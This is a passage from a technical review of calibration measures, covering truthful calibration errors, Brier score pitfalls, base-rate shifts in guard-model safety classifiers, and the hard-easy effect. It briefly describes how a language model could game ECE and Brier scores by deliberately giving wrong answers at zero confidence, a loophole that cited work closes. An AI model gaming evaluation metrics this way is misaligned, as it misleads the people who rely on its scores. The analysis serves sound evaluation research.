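In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) asked whether a calibration measure can avoid this. They call a measure truthful if stating the true probabilities at least approximately minimizes its expected value. They also require it to be complete, meaning that a correct forecaster's error approaches zero as the number of items grows, and sound, meaning that a systematically wrong forecaster's error does not. The Brier score is truthful but not complete, because someone who correctly gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads scores 0.25 after any number of tosses.

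Hartline and colleagues found the first measure that satisfies all three conditions exactly, for forecasts that the forecaster makes all at once and outcomes that are independent. It requires only a small change to the squared binned error. As before, let $D_b$ be the sum of confidence minus outcome over the items in bin $b$. The usual squared error divides each $D_b^2$ by the size of the bin, so each bin adds about the same amount of noise however many items it holds. A forecaster who uses fewer bins therefore has less noise. Without that division, the expected score for true probabilities $q_i$ and stated ones $c_i$ is

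$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_b D_b^2\Bigr] = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_b\Bigl(\sum_{i\in b}(c_i-q_i)\Bigr)^2 + \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)$$

The last term, the noise, is the same however the forecaster's statements sort the items into bins, because the variances of independent outcomes add up. The first term is never negative and is zero for an honest forecaster, so a forecaster cannot get a better score by being dishonest.

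Some sets of bins give an unsound measure. With a single bin, for example, opposite errors can cancel. Hartline and colleagues use two bins, separated by a threshold drawn at random between 0 and 1, and average the result over all thresholds. They call this the averaged two-bin calibration error. For the 100 answers at 0.9 and 0.3, thresholds between those two values separate the groups and give an error of 0.005. All other thresholds put both groups in one bin, where their errors cancel. The thresholds that separate the groups make up 60% of the range, so the average is 0.003.

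Honest forecasting sometimes improves the expected score only slightly. In the example with 1,000 events, the expected score is 0.000241 for the honest forecaster and 0.000250 for the one who always says 0.5, a difference far too small to detect in a single test.

Forecasters can also game a score when they state confidence in their own answers. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* that a forecaster who chooses the answer also chooses which outcome counts as a success. A language model could give answers it knows are wrong, state a confidence of 0 each time, and get a perfect ECE. It would also get a perfect Brier score, because the Brier score is proper for the confidence in a given answer but not for the choice of answer.

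Lu and colleagues close the loophole in their squared measure by adding a small penalty, the share of wrong answers divided by the number of items. Adding the full share of wrong answers does the same for the Brier score. An answer that has probability $q$ of being correct, and is stated with confidence $q$, then has an expected loss of $1-q^2$, which is lowest for the most likely answer.

They also tested whether truthful measures rank models more consistently. They trained versions of one small image classifier on different subsets of CIFAR-100, applied temperature scaling and computed the errors with 5 and with 2,000 bins. Changing the number of bins reversed the relationship between calibration error and predictive quality under the usual confidence-based error, but not under the truthful errors.

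This stability arises partly because a truthful error measures more than miscalibration. For a well-calibrated forecaster, only the noise term remains, and it equals the expected Brier score divided by $N$. Ranking nearly calibrated models by a truthful error is therefore much like ranking them by their Brier scores, which do not depend on bins.

### Forecasters who can repair their record

A forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast can cheat in another way. Haghtalab and colleagues describe a sequence of blocks with three events each. The first event is a fair coin toss, the second never happens and the third always does. The honest forecasts are 0.5, 0 and 1. With 100 blocks, chance variation in the coin tosses gives the honest forecaster an average ECE of about 0.013.

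A strategic forecaster also starts each block with 0.5. After heads, it forecasts 0.5 again for the event it knows will not happen, and after tails, it does so for the event it knows will happen. Exactly half of its 0.5 forecasts then come true, and its ECE is zero. Its average Brier score is 0.167, twice the honest forecaster's 0.083.

A forecaster can lower its smooth calibration error, distance from calibration or Laplace kernel error by misreporting later forecasts to offset past errors. Haghtalab and colleagues address this by computing the smooth calibration error on a random subset of the events, including each with probability one half, and averaging over all such subsets. The forecaster cannot know which past errors will count, so it cannot reliably offset them. An honest forecaster's expected error is then at most a constant multiple of the lowest that any strategy can achieve.

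Later papers found limits to this approach. In *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, Qiao and Zhao (2025) proved that no complete measure can be truthful for all sequences if it also limits how much people can lose by acting on the forecasts. They constructed a complete measure with this limit that is approximately truthful when the outcomes are independent.

Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) proved in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that no complete and sound measure can be exactly truthful when forecasts come one at a time. The reason is easiest to see for measures that ignore the order of events. Suppose $n$ coin tosses precede $n$ events that are certain to happen. In the rare case that every toss comes up tails, an honest forecaster has made $n$ forecasts of 0.5 with no successes. A forecaster who keeps saying 0.5 for the certain events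 will look perfectly calibrated, because $n$ of the $2n$ events given 0.5 happened.

This happens with probability $2^{-n}$, so the gain from cheating can be tiny. Gokul and colleagues constructed measures under which the honest forecaster's expected error is the lowest possible multiplied by a factor that approaches 1 almost exponentially fast. Each measure subtracts an allowance for chance from the smooth calibration error and adds a small multiple of the Brier score.

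These results matter for daily weather forecasts and forecasting tournaments. A language model that answers a benchmark without seeing whether its answers were correct cannot repair its record in this way, but it can still benefit from stating vague confidences.

### What a low Brier score leaves open

For most comparisons of models on the same items, the Brier score is simpler than a truthful calibration measure and hard to exploit. But a low Brier score does not show good calibration. Hoessly (2025), in *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models*, simulated patients with risks spread evenly from 0 to 1. One model overestimated each risk by 0.1, and another was off by 0.1 in a random direction. Both had a median Brier score of 0.176. The second model is almost perfectly calibrated, because the patients it assigns a risk of 0.5 are an even mix of those with true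 risks of 0.4 and 0.6. Telling the models apart requires decomposing the score, because the first model's errors increase the reliability term while the second's reduce resolution.

Proper scores can also rank two imperfect forecasts differently. Hoessly gives the example of an event with a true probability of 0.1, for which one model predicts 0 and another predicts 0.25. The expected Brier score is 0.1 for the first and 0.1125 for the second, so the forecast that the event is impossible ranks better. The expected log score is infinite for the first and 0.40 for the second, which reverses the ranking.

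The difference grows as the event becomes rarer. If the true probability is 1% and a model assigns 0.01%, the expected Brier score is only 1% worse than for a forecast of 1%, while the expected log score is 65% worse. The log score is therefore the better choice if underestimating a rare event would be dangerous. However, a single wrong answer given with 100% confidence makes the average log score infinite. Evaluators have to cap the confidence values to prevent this, and the result then depends on the cap.

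The Brier score depends heavily on which items are forecast. A forecast error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the expected score, but raising the true risk from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.07 even when the forecasts are perfect. In Hoessly's simulations, an osteoporosis model that stated every risk 0.1 too high had a median Brier score of 0.064, while a perfect model of smoking had 0.168. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same set of forecasting situations. They add that skill scores, which compare a forecast's score with that of a reference forecast, are generally not proper.

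Brier scores from two populations may not be comparable even when the base rates are equal. In another of Hoessly's comparisons, the event occurred about half the time in both populations. A perfect model had a median score of 0.200 in the population where most risks were near 0.5. A model with random errors of up to 0.2 had a better median score, 0.179, in the population where the risks were spread evenly from 0 to 1.

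## Base rates and rare events

An event's base rate affects calibration scores in two ways. Forecasts for a rare event are usually close to zero, so even badly wrong ones produce small gaps between forecast and observed frequency, and therefore a low ECE. If the event is more common in the test set than in deployment, probabilities calibrated on the test set are too high in deployment.

### Why rare events give low scores

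Suppose no true probability is above 0.5, and a forecaster reports double the true probability on every item. When the true probability is $q$, the forecast is too high by $2q - q = q$, and the average of $q$ over all items is the base rate. The true calibration error is therefore 0.30 when the base rate is 30% and 0.01 when it is 1%, although the forecaster makes the same mistake in both cases.

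At a base rate of 1%, a classifier that always answers "no" with full confidence has a calibration error of only 0.01, even though it never detects anything. Always forecasting 1% reduces the error to zero, which is why *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) warns that calibration metrics can mislead when one class is much more common than the others.

The gap in a bin can't be larger than the bin's mean forecast plus its event frequency, so ECE can't exceed the overall mean forecast plus the base rate. If both are 1%, ECE is at most 0.02, and any such model meets a target such as "below 0.05".

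Matsubara, Tax and colleagues (2023), in *TCE*, showed the effect with simulated data. They trained one logistic regression on data with a 50% base rate and another on data with a 1% base rate, then tested each on 6,000 items at its training base rate, a lower one and a higher one. The last column gives their measure, test-based calibration error (TCE).

| Base rate in training | Base rate in test | ECE | TCE |
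|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.0138 | 7.3% |
| 50% | 40% | 0.0963 | 96.1% |
| 50% | 60% | 0.1097 | 98.8% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.0017 | 3.4% |
| 1% | 0% | 0.0094 | 95.5% |
| 1% | 2% | 0.0139 | 92.3% |

A model that forecast an event that never happened had an ECE of 0.0094. The well-calibrated model at 50% had a higher ECE of 0.0138, which is roughly what chance alone produces with 6,000 items and ten bins.

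### Testing forecasts instead of measuring gaps

TCE replaces the size of the gap with a statistical test:

1. Form bins with a version of the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm that keeps between 5% and 20% of the items in each bin.
2. For each forecast in a bin, use a binomial test to check whether the bin's outcomes are compatible with that probability.
3. Report the percentage of forecasts that the test rejects.

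Suppose a bin has 1,000 items and 10 events. A forecast of 0.0001 implies 0.1 events, so a statistical test rejects it. If the bin instead has 500 events, a forecast of 0.49 implies 490, and chance can explain the difference. The gap between the forecast and the observed rate is about 0.01 in both cases, but the first forecast is too low by a factor of 100.

Matsubara and colleagues tested five kinds of model on a web-page dataset with few positive cases. The ECEs looked good, at between 0.004 and 0.023, but the TCEs ranged from 40% to almost 100%. The support vector machine had the lowest ECE and logistic regression the lowest TCE.

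The test in TCE rejects forecasts for smaller errors as the data grow. With 100,000 items and 50,000 events in the bin, it would also reject a forecast of 0.49. It can even reject correct forecasts. If a bin holds 1,000 calibrated forecasts spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.5, about 40% of the events occur, and a test at the 5% level rejects the 70% of forecasts that are more than 0.03 away from 0.4.

This may explain a result on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, where the task was to tell dogs from everything else and the base rate was 12.5%. A 152-layer ResNet had an ECE of only 0.0012, about a hundredth of the base rate, but a TCE of 16%. TCE is better at showing that a model's errors on rare events are not due to chance than at showing how much they matter. To judge the size of the errors, one can divide ECE by the base rate. This ratio is 1 for the forecaster who doubles every probability, whether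 the base rate is 1% or 30%.

Matsubara and colleagues left the theory of TCE, including how many items a bin needs, to future research. Several later proposals for imbalanced data instead give rare classes more weight in ECE, which creates a different problem, discussed below.

### What a calibrated score means at another base rate

Let $\pi$ be the base rate in the test set, and let $s$ be a score that is calibrated there. Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability of no event:

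$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{P(\text{score } s \mid \text{event})}{P(\text{score } s \mid \text{no event})}$$

If the base rate changes to $\pi'$ and the last fraction stays the same, dividing the new equation by the old one gives the corrected probability $s'$:

$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

A score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. If half the test items are positive and the new base rate is 1%, the odds become 9 × 1/99 = 1/11, a probability of 0.083. The table gives the adjusted probabilities for other scores from a half-positive test set.

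| Score | At a base rate of 10% | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

Now take a classifier that flags dangerous requests and gives only two scores, 0.9 and 0.1. On a test set of 1,000 dangerous and 1,000 safe requests, it gives 0.9 to 900 of the dangerous ones and 100 of the safe ones. It is perfectly calibrated on this set. If 1% of requests in deployment are dangerous, 10,000 of them would divide like this:

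| Score | Dangerous | Safe | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90 | 990 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 8,910 | 0.001 |

The ECE for the probability of danger rises from 0 on the test set to 0.176 in deployment, although the classifier hasn't changed. If we score the classifier's answers instead, confidence is always 0.9 and accuracy is 90% in both settings, so the ECE is zero in both, even though 92% of the requests flagged in deployment are safe.

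### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that the distribution of features within each class is the same in deployment as in the test set. The proportions of dangerous and safe requests can differ, but the requests in each class must still resemble the test requests in that class.

*Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of collecting data that affect this assumption. Label-based sampling picks items by their outcome, for example to get equal numbers of malignant and benign lung nodules. If the choice within each class is random, the assumption holds. Feature-based sampling picks items by their characteristics, such as the patient's age, and can change the base rate in a way that needs no correction.

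Suppose half of all requests about explosives are dangerous, along with 1% of all other requests, and a classifier gives the two groups scores of 0.5 and 0.01. Half of the test set is about explosives, but only 1% of requests in deployment are. The base rate falls from 25.5% to 1.5%, yet both scores are still correct. The Bayes correction would wrongly lower 0.5 to 0.04, because the mix of dangerous requests has changed. Requests about explosives made up 98% of dangerous requests in the test set but make up only a third in deployment.

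The hardest case combines the two. Le Folgoc and colleagues describe clinicians who assemble equal numbers of healthy and diseased cases and also discard those that seem trivial or ambiguous. It is then wrong to leave the scores uncorrected or to correct them only for the base rate. An evaluator who doesn't know the rule for discarding cases needs labelled cases from deployment.

### Thirty medical imaging tasks

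Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured the effect of not correcting for the base rate. They trained a neural network on each of 30 public medical classification tasks, which had two to eight classes and at least 1,200 images each. They then drew test sets from held-out images, making the largest class between 1 and 10 times the size of the smallest. With two classes and a ratio of 10, the smaller class has a base rate of about 9%.

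They compared the original networks with versions recalibrated by temperature scaling and by affine scaling. They measured class-wise calibration error, which treats each class as a separate yes/no event and averages the errors over the classes. This error generally rose as the test sets became less balanced, even with temperature scaling.

Temperature scaling cannot correct scores for a new base rate. By Bayes' rule, the correction adds the same constant to every item's log-odds, but temperature scaling can only multiply them. When the base rate falls from 50% to 1%, the constant is ln(1/99), or about −4.6. A score of 0.5 should then become 0.01, but its log-odds are zero, so it stays at 0.5 at every temperature.

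Affine scaling divides the network's raw scores by a temperature and adds a constant for each class. Godau and colleagues fitted the temperature and constants on held-out development data, weighting each item by its class's share in deployment divided by its share in the development data. If a class makes up 50% of the development data but 10% of deployment, each of its items counts as one fifth of an item. The method needs an estimate of the deployment base rates but no labelled images from deployment. It kept the error close to zero at every ratio, even when the estimated base rates were slightly off, whereas affine scaling without the weights did not.

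The study is strong evidence about the size of the problem, but it doesn't test the correction's assumption that the distribution within each class stays the same. Godau and colleagues guaranteed this by subsampling each class from the same data to make their deployment sets. Two real hospitals may also differ in their scanners or in how advanced their patients' diseases are. The authors recommend the correction only where the class causes the image, as when a disease changes a scan, and they still call for a check on data from the new site. Such checks may be rare, since only one of 53 papers that had used any of the same datasets since 2020 mentioned recalibration.

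When the event is very rare, the result also depends on a good estimate of the base rate. A score of 0.9 from a half-positive test set corresponds to a probability of 0.083 if the true base rate is 1%, and 0.155 if it is 2%.

### Rare classes in multi-class scores

With more than two classes, ECE usually measures calibration only for the class with the highest predicted probability. Suppose a model gives every patient a 90% probability of being healthy, 9% of having a mild disease and 1% of having a fatal one. In fact, 90% are healthy, 1% have the mild disease and 9% have the fatal one. The top answer, "healthy", is right 90% of the time, so ECE is zero. Class-wise error, which averages the gaps for the three classes, is (0 + 0.08 + 0.08)/3 = 0.053, and the separate gaps show that the probabilities for the mild and fatal diseases are wrong.

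Class-wise scores don't remove the effect of scale, because each rare class is a rare event whose error is small in absolute terms. Scoring only the items that the model assigned to a class avoids this, but there may be very few of them. In a test set of 2,000 items, a model might assign only 20 to a class that makes up 1% of the set. At a confidence of 0.8, chance alone produces an average gap of 0.07 between confidence and accuracy in a group that small.

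Some researchers group items by their true class instead. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* groups patients this way for 25 clinical conditions in intensive care. MedFuse, a model that combines health records with chest X-rays, had an average ECE of 2.1 percentage points overall, but 49.2 points on patients who had the condition and 8.9 on those who did not. The paper concludes that ordinary ECE conceals severe miscalibration.

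That conclusion goes too far, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can have a large error on the positive cases. If 6% of patients have a disease and a forecaster gives everyone a 6% risk, ECE is zero, but the error is 94 points among patients with the disease and 6 among the others. For one group of respiratory diseases, MedFuse's errors were 92.1 and 5.5, with an ECE of 0.7. These results suggest that MedFuse can hardly tell who has the disease, rather than that its probabilities are wrong.

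The positive-class error is still useful as a warning, because conditions with a higher value gained less when the model could refer its uncertain cases to a doctor. When the researchers tried to lower this error by giving positive cases more weight in training, it fell, but ordinary calibration got worse, with average ECE rising from 2.1 to 4.9. Bayes' rule implies a change in this direction, since extra weight on positive cases acts like a higher base rate and raises all the predicted probabilities.

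### What equal class weights reward

Several measures give rare classes more influence. *Explain then Rank* (2024) uses a class-balanced ECE for models that rate search results from 0 to 3. Ordinary ECE was lower for a model whose ratings clustered near the bottom of the scale, while the balanced version was lower for a model that used more of the scale (1.084 against 1.137). *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (2024) reweights the bins by an adjustable amount, because the majority class otherwise dominates the score. Lane lists a contraharmonic ECE, which divides the sum of the squared class errors by the sum of the class errors, so that the worst classes count most. A stratified Brier score computes the Brier score separately for each class.

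The objection to equal class weights is that they answer a different question from the one that matters in deployment. Suppose we average the Brier scores of the two classes with equal weight. Up to a constant factor, the expected loss for an item with true probability $q$ and forecast $p$ is

$$\frac{q}{\pi}(1-p)^2 + \frac{1-q}{1-\pi}\,p^2$$

It is lowest when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

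Giving the dangerous and safe classes equal weight rewards probabilities that would be right if half of all requests were dangerous. If the real base rate is 1%, the best forecast for a request with an 8.3% chance of being dangerous becomes 0.9, which is the result of using Bayes' rule to change the base rate to 50%. These probabilities would badly mislead anyone who used them to plan how many flagged requests reviewers will have to clear.

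At a base rate of 1%, equal weights count each dangerous item 99 times as much as each safe one. The defence for this is that missing a rare event is worse than raising a false alarm. A ratio of 99 may be about right, but it comes from the base rate and not from a judgement about harm. Keeping the deployment probabilities and stating separately how bad each kind of error is would be clearer. For example, if a missed danger is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, a system should flag every request whose probability of being dangerous is above 1/51, or about 2%.

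### Classifiers that flag dangerous requests

Safety test sets usually contain far more dangerous requests than real traffic does. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models, which are language models that label requests or responses as safe or unsafe. The table shows ECE in percentage points for two of them on seven sets of requests. The last column shows WildGuard's ECE after contextual calibration, an adjustment that needs no labelled data.

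| Test set | Share unsafe | Llama-Guard | WildGuard | WildGuard, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 13% | 11.0 | 19.8 | 39.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 31% | 9.0 | 33.8 | 58.7 |
| WildGuardMix | 44% | 28.6 | 19.7 | 18.6 |
| XSTest | 44% | 20.5 | 5.0 | 25.5 |
| Aegis | 65% | 29.6 | 12.0 | 26.5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100% | 32.6 | 4.4 | 0.2 |
| HarmBench | 100% | 68.1 | 6.3 | 0.1 |

The test sets also differ in content and in how they define "unsafe", so the base rate is only one reason for the variation. Its influence is clearest in the last column. Contextual calibration divides the probability of each label by the probability the model gives that label for an empty request, here a single space. WildGuard rated the space 99.5% safe, so the adjustment multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 199, as if the base rate had risen from 0.5% to 50%. This nearly eliminates the error on the two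 sets where every request is unsafe. On one of them, HarmBench, a classifier that called everything unsafe with full confidence would have an ECE of zero. The adjustment nearly doubles the error on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, which have the smallest shares of unsafe requests. On the three sets in between, the error rises on XSTest and Aegis and falls slightly on WildGuardMix.

Base rates in real traffic can be thousands of times lower than in a half-positive dataset. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. At a base rate of 0.05%, a score of 0.9 that was calibrated on a half-positive dataset means a probability of about 1 in 220. Training sets can be just as unrepresentative. *SafeThinker* (2026) trained its safety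 classifier on data that was about 45% harmful.

Developers who use someone else's classifier often lack the numbers they need to make a correction. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a classifier that returns a score for each of 13 categories of harm. The document summarizes the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms in each category, but doesn't report calibration error or base rates.

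The correction may fail even when the base rates are known, because evaluators also select requests within each class. For its mental-health tests, OpenAI chose conversations that were highly likely to provoke bad responses, and it notes that the error rates don't represent average traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* gives the same warning about tests built around cases that earlier models handled poorly. XSTest includes safe requests worded like dangerous ones.

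Such selection can cause errors in both directions for the classifier with scores of 0.9 and 0.1. Correcting for a base rate of 1% turns 0.9 into 0.083, assuming that 10% of safe requests in deployment get the high score. If the safe test requests were unusually tricky and only 0.5% of ordinary safe requests get the high score, the true probability is 0.65. If instead real attackers disguise their requests better than those in the test set, so that only 25% of dangerous requests get the high score, the true probability is 0.02.

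A sample of ordinary traffic can replace the assumption about safe requests, but it has to be large. Suppose a classifier raises no false alarms on 1,000 ordinary safe messages. Its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. With a base rate of 0.05%, 10,000 messages would include 5 dangerous ones and could produce up to 30 false alarms. Even if the classifier caught all 5, perhaps only one in seven flagged messages would be dangerous.

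## Mixing easy and hard questions

An earlier example described a model that states a confidence of 0.8 for every answer and gets 95% of easy questions and 65% of hard ones right. If a share $h$ of the questions is hard, the model's accuracy is $0.95 - 0.30h$. All the answers fall into one bin, so with unlimited data

$$\text{ECE} = \bigl|0.80 - (0.95 - 0.30h)\bigr| = |0.30h - 0.15|$$

| Share of hard questions | Accuracy | Overconfidence | ECE |
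|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | −0.15 | 0.15 |
| 20% | 0.89 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.71 | +0.09 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0.65 | +0.15 | 0.15 |

In every row, the model's confidence is off by 15 points on every question. On the balanced set, the errors cancel, so ECE is zero. If someone uses this model only for hard questions, 35% of its answers will be wrong, not the 20% its confidence implies.

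The mix affects ECE less when the model gives easy and hard questions different confidences. If its confidence were 0.85 on easy questions and 0.75 on hard ones, with the same accuracies, confidence would differ from accuracy by 0.10 on each kind. The two values fall into different bins, so ECE would be 0.10 for every mix, although overconfidence would still range from −0.10 to +0.10. Most real models' confidences on easy and hard questions partly overlap, so each bin contains both kinds in proportions that depend on the test.

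If all the groups use the same bin edges, the merging inequality implies that the pooled ECE can't exceed the average of the groups' own ECEs, weighted by group size. The two are equal only if no bin combines groups on which the model errs in opposite directions. For the model whose confidence is always 0.8, the average is 0.15 whatever the mix, while the pooled ECE can be anything from 0 to 0.15. A developer can therefore lower a model's ECE by adding questions on which it errs in the other direction, even if it is badly calibrated on those too. If each group has its own equal-mass bins, the inequality can fail, because errors may cancel within a group's wide bins but not within the pooled bins.

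### Calibration within groups and grouping loss

A model is calibrated within groups if its confidence matches its accuracy in each group $g$ separately:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid C = c,\, G = g) = c$$

Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated within each of a large collection of groups, which may overlap, such as hard questions, chemistry questions and questions in Spanish. A model that meets this requirement stays calibrated however an evaluator mixes the groups, as long as each group keeps the same kinds of questions. A model calibrated only on the pooled set can become miscalibrated when the mix changes.

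Grouping loss measures what pooling hides without naming the groups in advance. Let $Q$ be the probability of success on an item, given everything known about the item, and let $O$ be the overall success rate at the stated confidence. The expected Brier score then splits into

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}(C-O)^2}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}(O-Q)^2}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,Q(1-Q)}_{\text{irreducible loss}}$$

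If all easy questions are equally easy and all hard ones equally hard, the model with a constant confidence of 0.8 has a calibration loss of 0 and a grouping loss of 0.0225 on the balanced set. With 80% hard questions, these losses are 0.0081 and 0.0144, and with only hard questions, they are 0.0225 and 0. Their sum is always 0.0225 because the model's confidence differs from the true probability by 0.15 on every question. Changing the mix only moves error between the two terms, and ECE does not measure grouping loss.

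Nobody knows the true probability for each item of a real test, so *Beyond calibration* (2022) estimates a lower bound on the grouping loss. It uses a decision tree to divide items with similar confidence into regions, based on the network's last internal layer, and measures how much success rates differ between regions. If the tree misses relevant differences, the bound is too low, but a high bound is enough to reject a model. The paper found that image and language networks could be well calibrated, in some cases after recalibration, and still have very different success rates on items with the same confidence. For the image classifier ConvNeXt, grouping loss was larger than calibration loss.

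A wide range of difficulty can also make confidences look more informative than they are. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated 100,000 questions with difficulties spread evenly from 0 to 1 and ten answers to each. One confidence estimator used only the question's difficulty, so it gave right and wrong answers to the same question the same confidence. Its ECE was 0.01. Its AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, was 0.83. On questions of equal difficulty, its AUROC would be 0.5, no better than guessing.

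### The hard-easy effect

The hard-easy effect is the tendency to be overconfident on hard sets of questions and less overconfident, or underconfident, on easy ones. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described it in 1977. They had people answer two-option general-knowledge questions and state a confidence between 0.5 and 1. They estimated that overconfidence turned into underconfidence when people got about 80% of the questions right.

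A second study, *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), classified its questions as easy or hard in advance. Each of the 500 questions compared two numbers, such as the populations of Las Vegas and Miami. The 250 with the largest ratios between the two numbers counted as easy and the rest as hard. The participants were 12 untrained people, 15 who had practised with feedback on their calibration, and eight researchers who knew the literature, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff. Together they got 81% of the easy questions and 58% of the hard ones right.

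Lichtenstein and Fischhoff measured how well confidence followed difficulty with the ratio

$$s = \frac{\text{conf}_{\text{easy}} - \text{conf}_{\text{hard}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{easy}} - \text{acc}_{\text{hard}}}$$

The ratio is 1 if a judge's confidence falls as much as accuracy, and 0 if confidence stays the same. It averaged 0.37 for untrained people, 0.30 for trained people and 0.60 for the experts. When accuracy falls by 24 points and the ratio is 0.37, confidence falls by only 9 points, so overconfidence rises by 15 points.

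This also affected the comparison between the groups. The trained participants had the best calibration scores on the full test. But their results on the hard and easy halves suggested that they would be neither over- nor underconfident on a test where they got about 63% right, close to their actual 67%. For the untrained group, that figure was 78%, but they got 68% right. For the experts, it was 58%, but they got 75% right. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff concluded that the trained group may just have been lucky with the difficulty of the test.

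### Random error and three statistical artefacts

Researchers initially blamed the way people think, such as their tendency to look for evidence that supports their first answer. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, pointed to random error in the stated probabilities instead.

For example, half the questions in a set have a 0.9 chance of a right answer and half have a 0.6 chance. A judge states the correct probability three times out of four and the other one the rest of the time. Among the answers with a stated confidence of 0.9, a quarter really have a 0.6 chance, so only 82.5% are right and the judge looks overconfident. But on the questions with a real chance of 0.9, the judge's average confidence is only 0.825, so the judge looks underconfident. The direction of the error depends on whether we group the answers by stated confidence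 or by difficulty.

*Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) identifies three ways a hard-easy effect can arise without any bias in people's thinking: scale-end effects, linear dependency and regression effects.

Scale-end effects arise because random errors in stated confidence can't go past the ends of the scale. Someone who is sure of an answer should say 1.0, so an upward error changes nothing, but a downward error lowers the stated confidence. Juslin and colleagues estimated that such errors have a standard deviation of about 0.14. Cutting off the upward half of them lowers average confidence by about 0.4 standard deviations, to 0.94, so people look 6 points underconfident on questions they always get right. At the bottom of the scale, errors can only raise the confidence of someone who is purely guessing, from 0.50 to an average of 0.56.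 The errors balance out around the middle of the scale, at 0.75.

Linear dependency arises because overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so a chance error in measured accuracy shifts measured overconfidence by the same amount in the opposite direction. For example, if people's true accuracy and mean confidence are both 75% on each of four topics, but by luck they get 80%, 70%, 80% and 70% right, their measured overconfidence is −5, +5, −5 and +5 points. This gives a perfect negative correlation with measured accuracy, although they have no bias on any topic.

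Regression effects arise because confidence and accuracy are imperfectly correlated. If the two vary equally across topics and have a correlation of 0.5, topics with accuracy 20 points below average will have mean confidence only 10 points below average. Part of this effect comes from noisy measurements and would disappear with enough data. The rest is a repeatable difference between the topics, which Juslin and colleagues accept as a more genuine effect. They still doubt that a thinking bias explains it, because a habit of looking for supporting evidence would have to become a habit of looking for contrary evidence as soon as people got more than 75% of the questions right.

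### A review of 130 sets of questions

Juslin and colleagues then reviewed studies that used two-option general-knowledge questions. In 35 of the samples, researchers had drawn the questions at random from a defined population, such as all German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. The other 95 were "selected" samples, which may contain more misleading questions.

| | Selected | Representative |
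|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Accuracy | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Overconfidence | +0.09 | +0.01 |
| Change in overconfidence per unit of accuracy | −0.72 | −0.53 |

People were equally confident on selected and representative samples of questions, but they were clearly overconfident only on the selected ones. Difficulty explains only part of this difference. Among hard samples matched for accuracy at about 65% correct, overconfidence averaged 0.10 for selected samples and 0.05 for representative ones.

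The last row measures the hard-easy effect. A slope of −0.72 means that overconfidence tends to be about seven points higher on a set where people get ten percentage points fewer answers right. To find out how much of the slope was an artefact, Juslin and colleagues corrected 17 representative samples from their own laboratory. They corrected for the scale ends with a model of random response error, and for linear dependency with a method from Klayman and colleagues. That method splits the questions into two halves, measures accuracy on one and overconfidence on the other, and then swaps them.

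| Correction | Slope | 95% margin | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.63 | ±0.31 | 51% |
| Scale ends | −0.41 | ±0.31 | 31% |
| Linear dependency | −0.42 | ±0.27 | 23% |
| Both | −0.20 | ±0.27 | 6% |

With both corrections, the predicted overconfidence was 3 points for a set with 50% right answers and −6 points for a set with 100%. This is good evidence that artefacts account for much of the effect in these samples. It is weaker evidence that they account for all of it, because the margin of error for the slope runs from −0.47 to +0.07. Splitting the questions also makes the measured accuracy of each half less precise, which pulls the slope towards zero even if the effect is real. Juslin and colleagues themselves warn that errors may accumulate when one correction is applied on top of another.

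Harvey (1997) also objected that supporters of the regression explanation seem to use "overconfidence" for a different phenomenon from the one psychologists had set out to explain.

### Measuring difficulty with separate data

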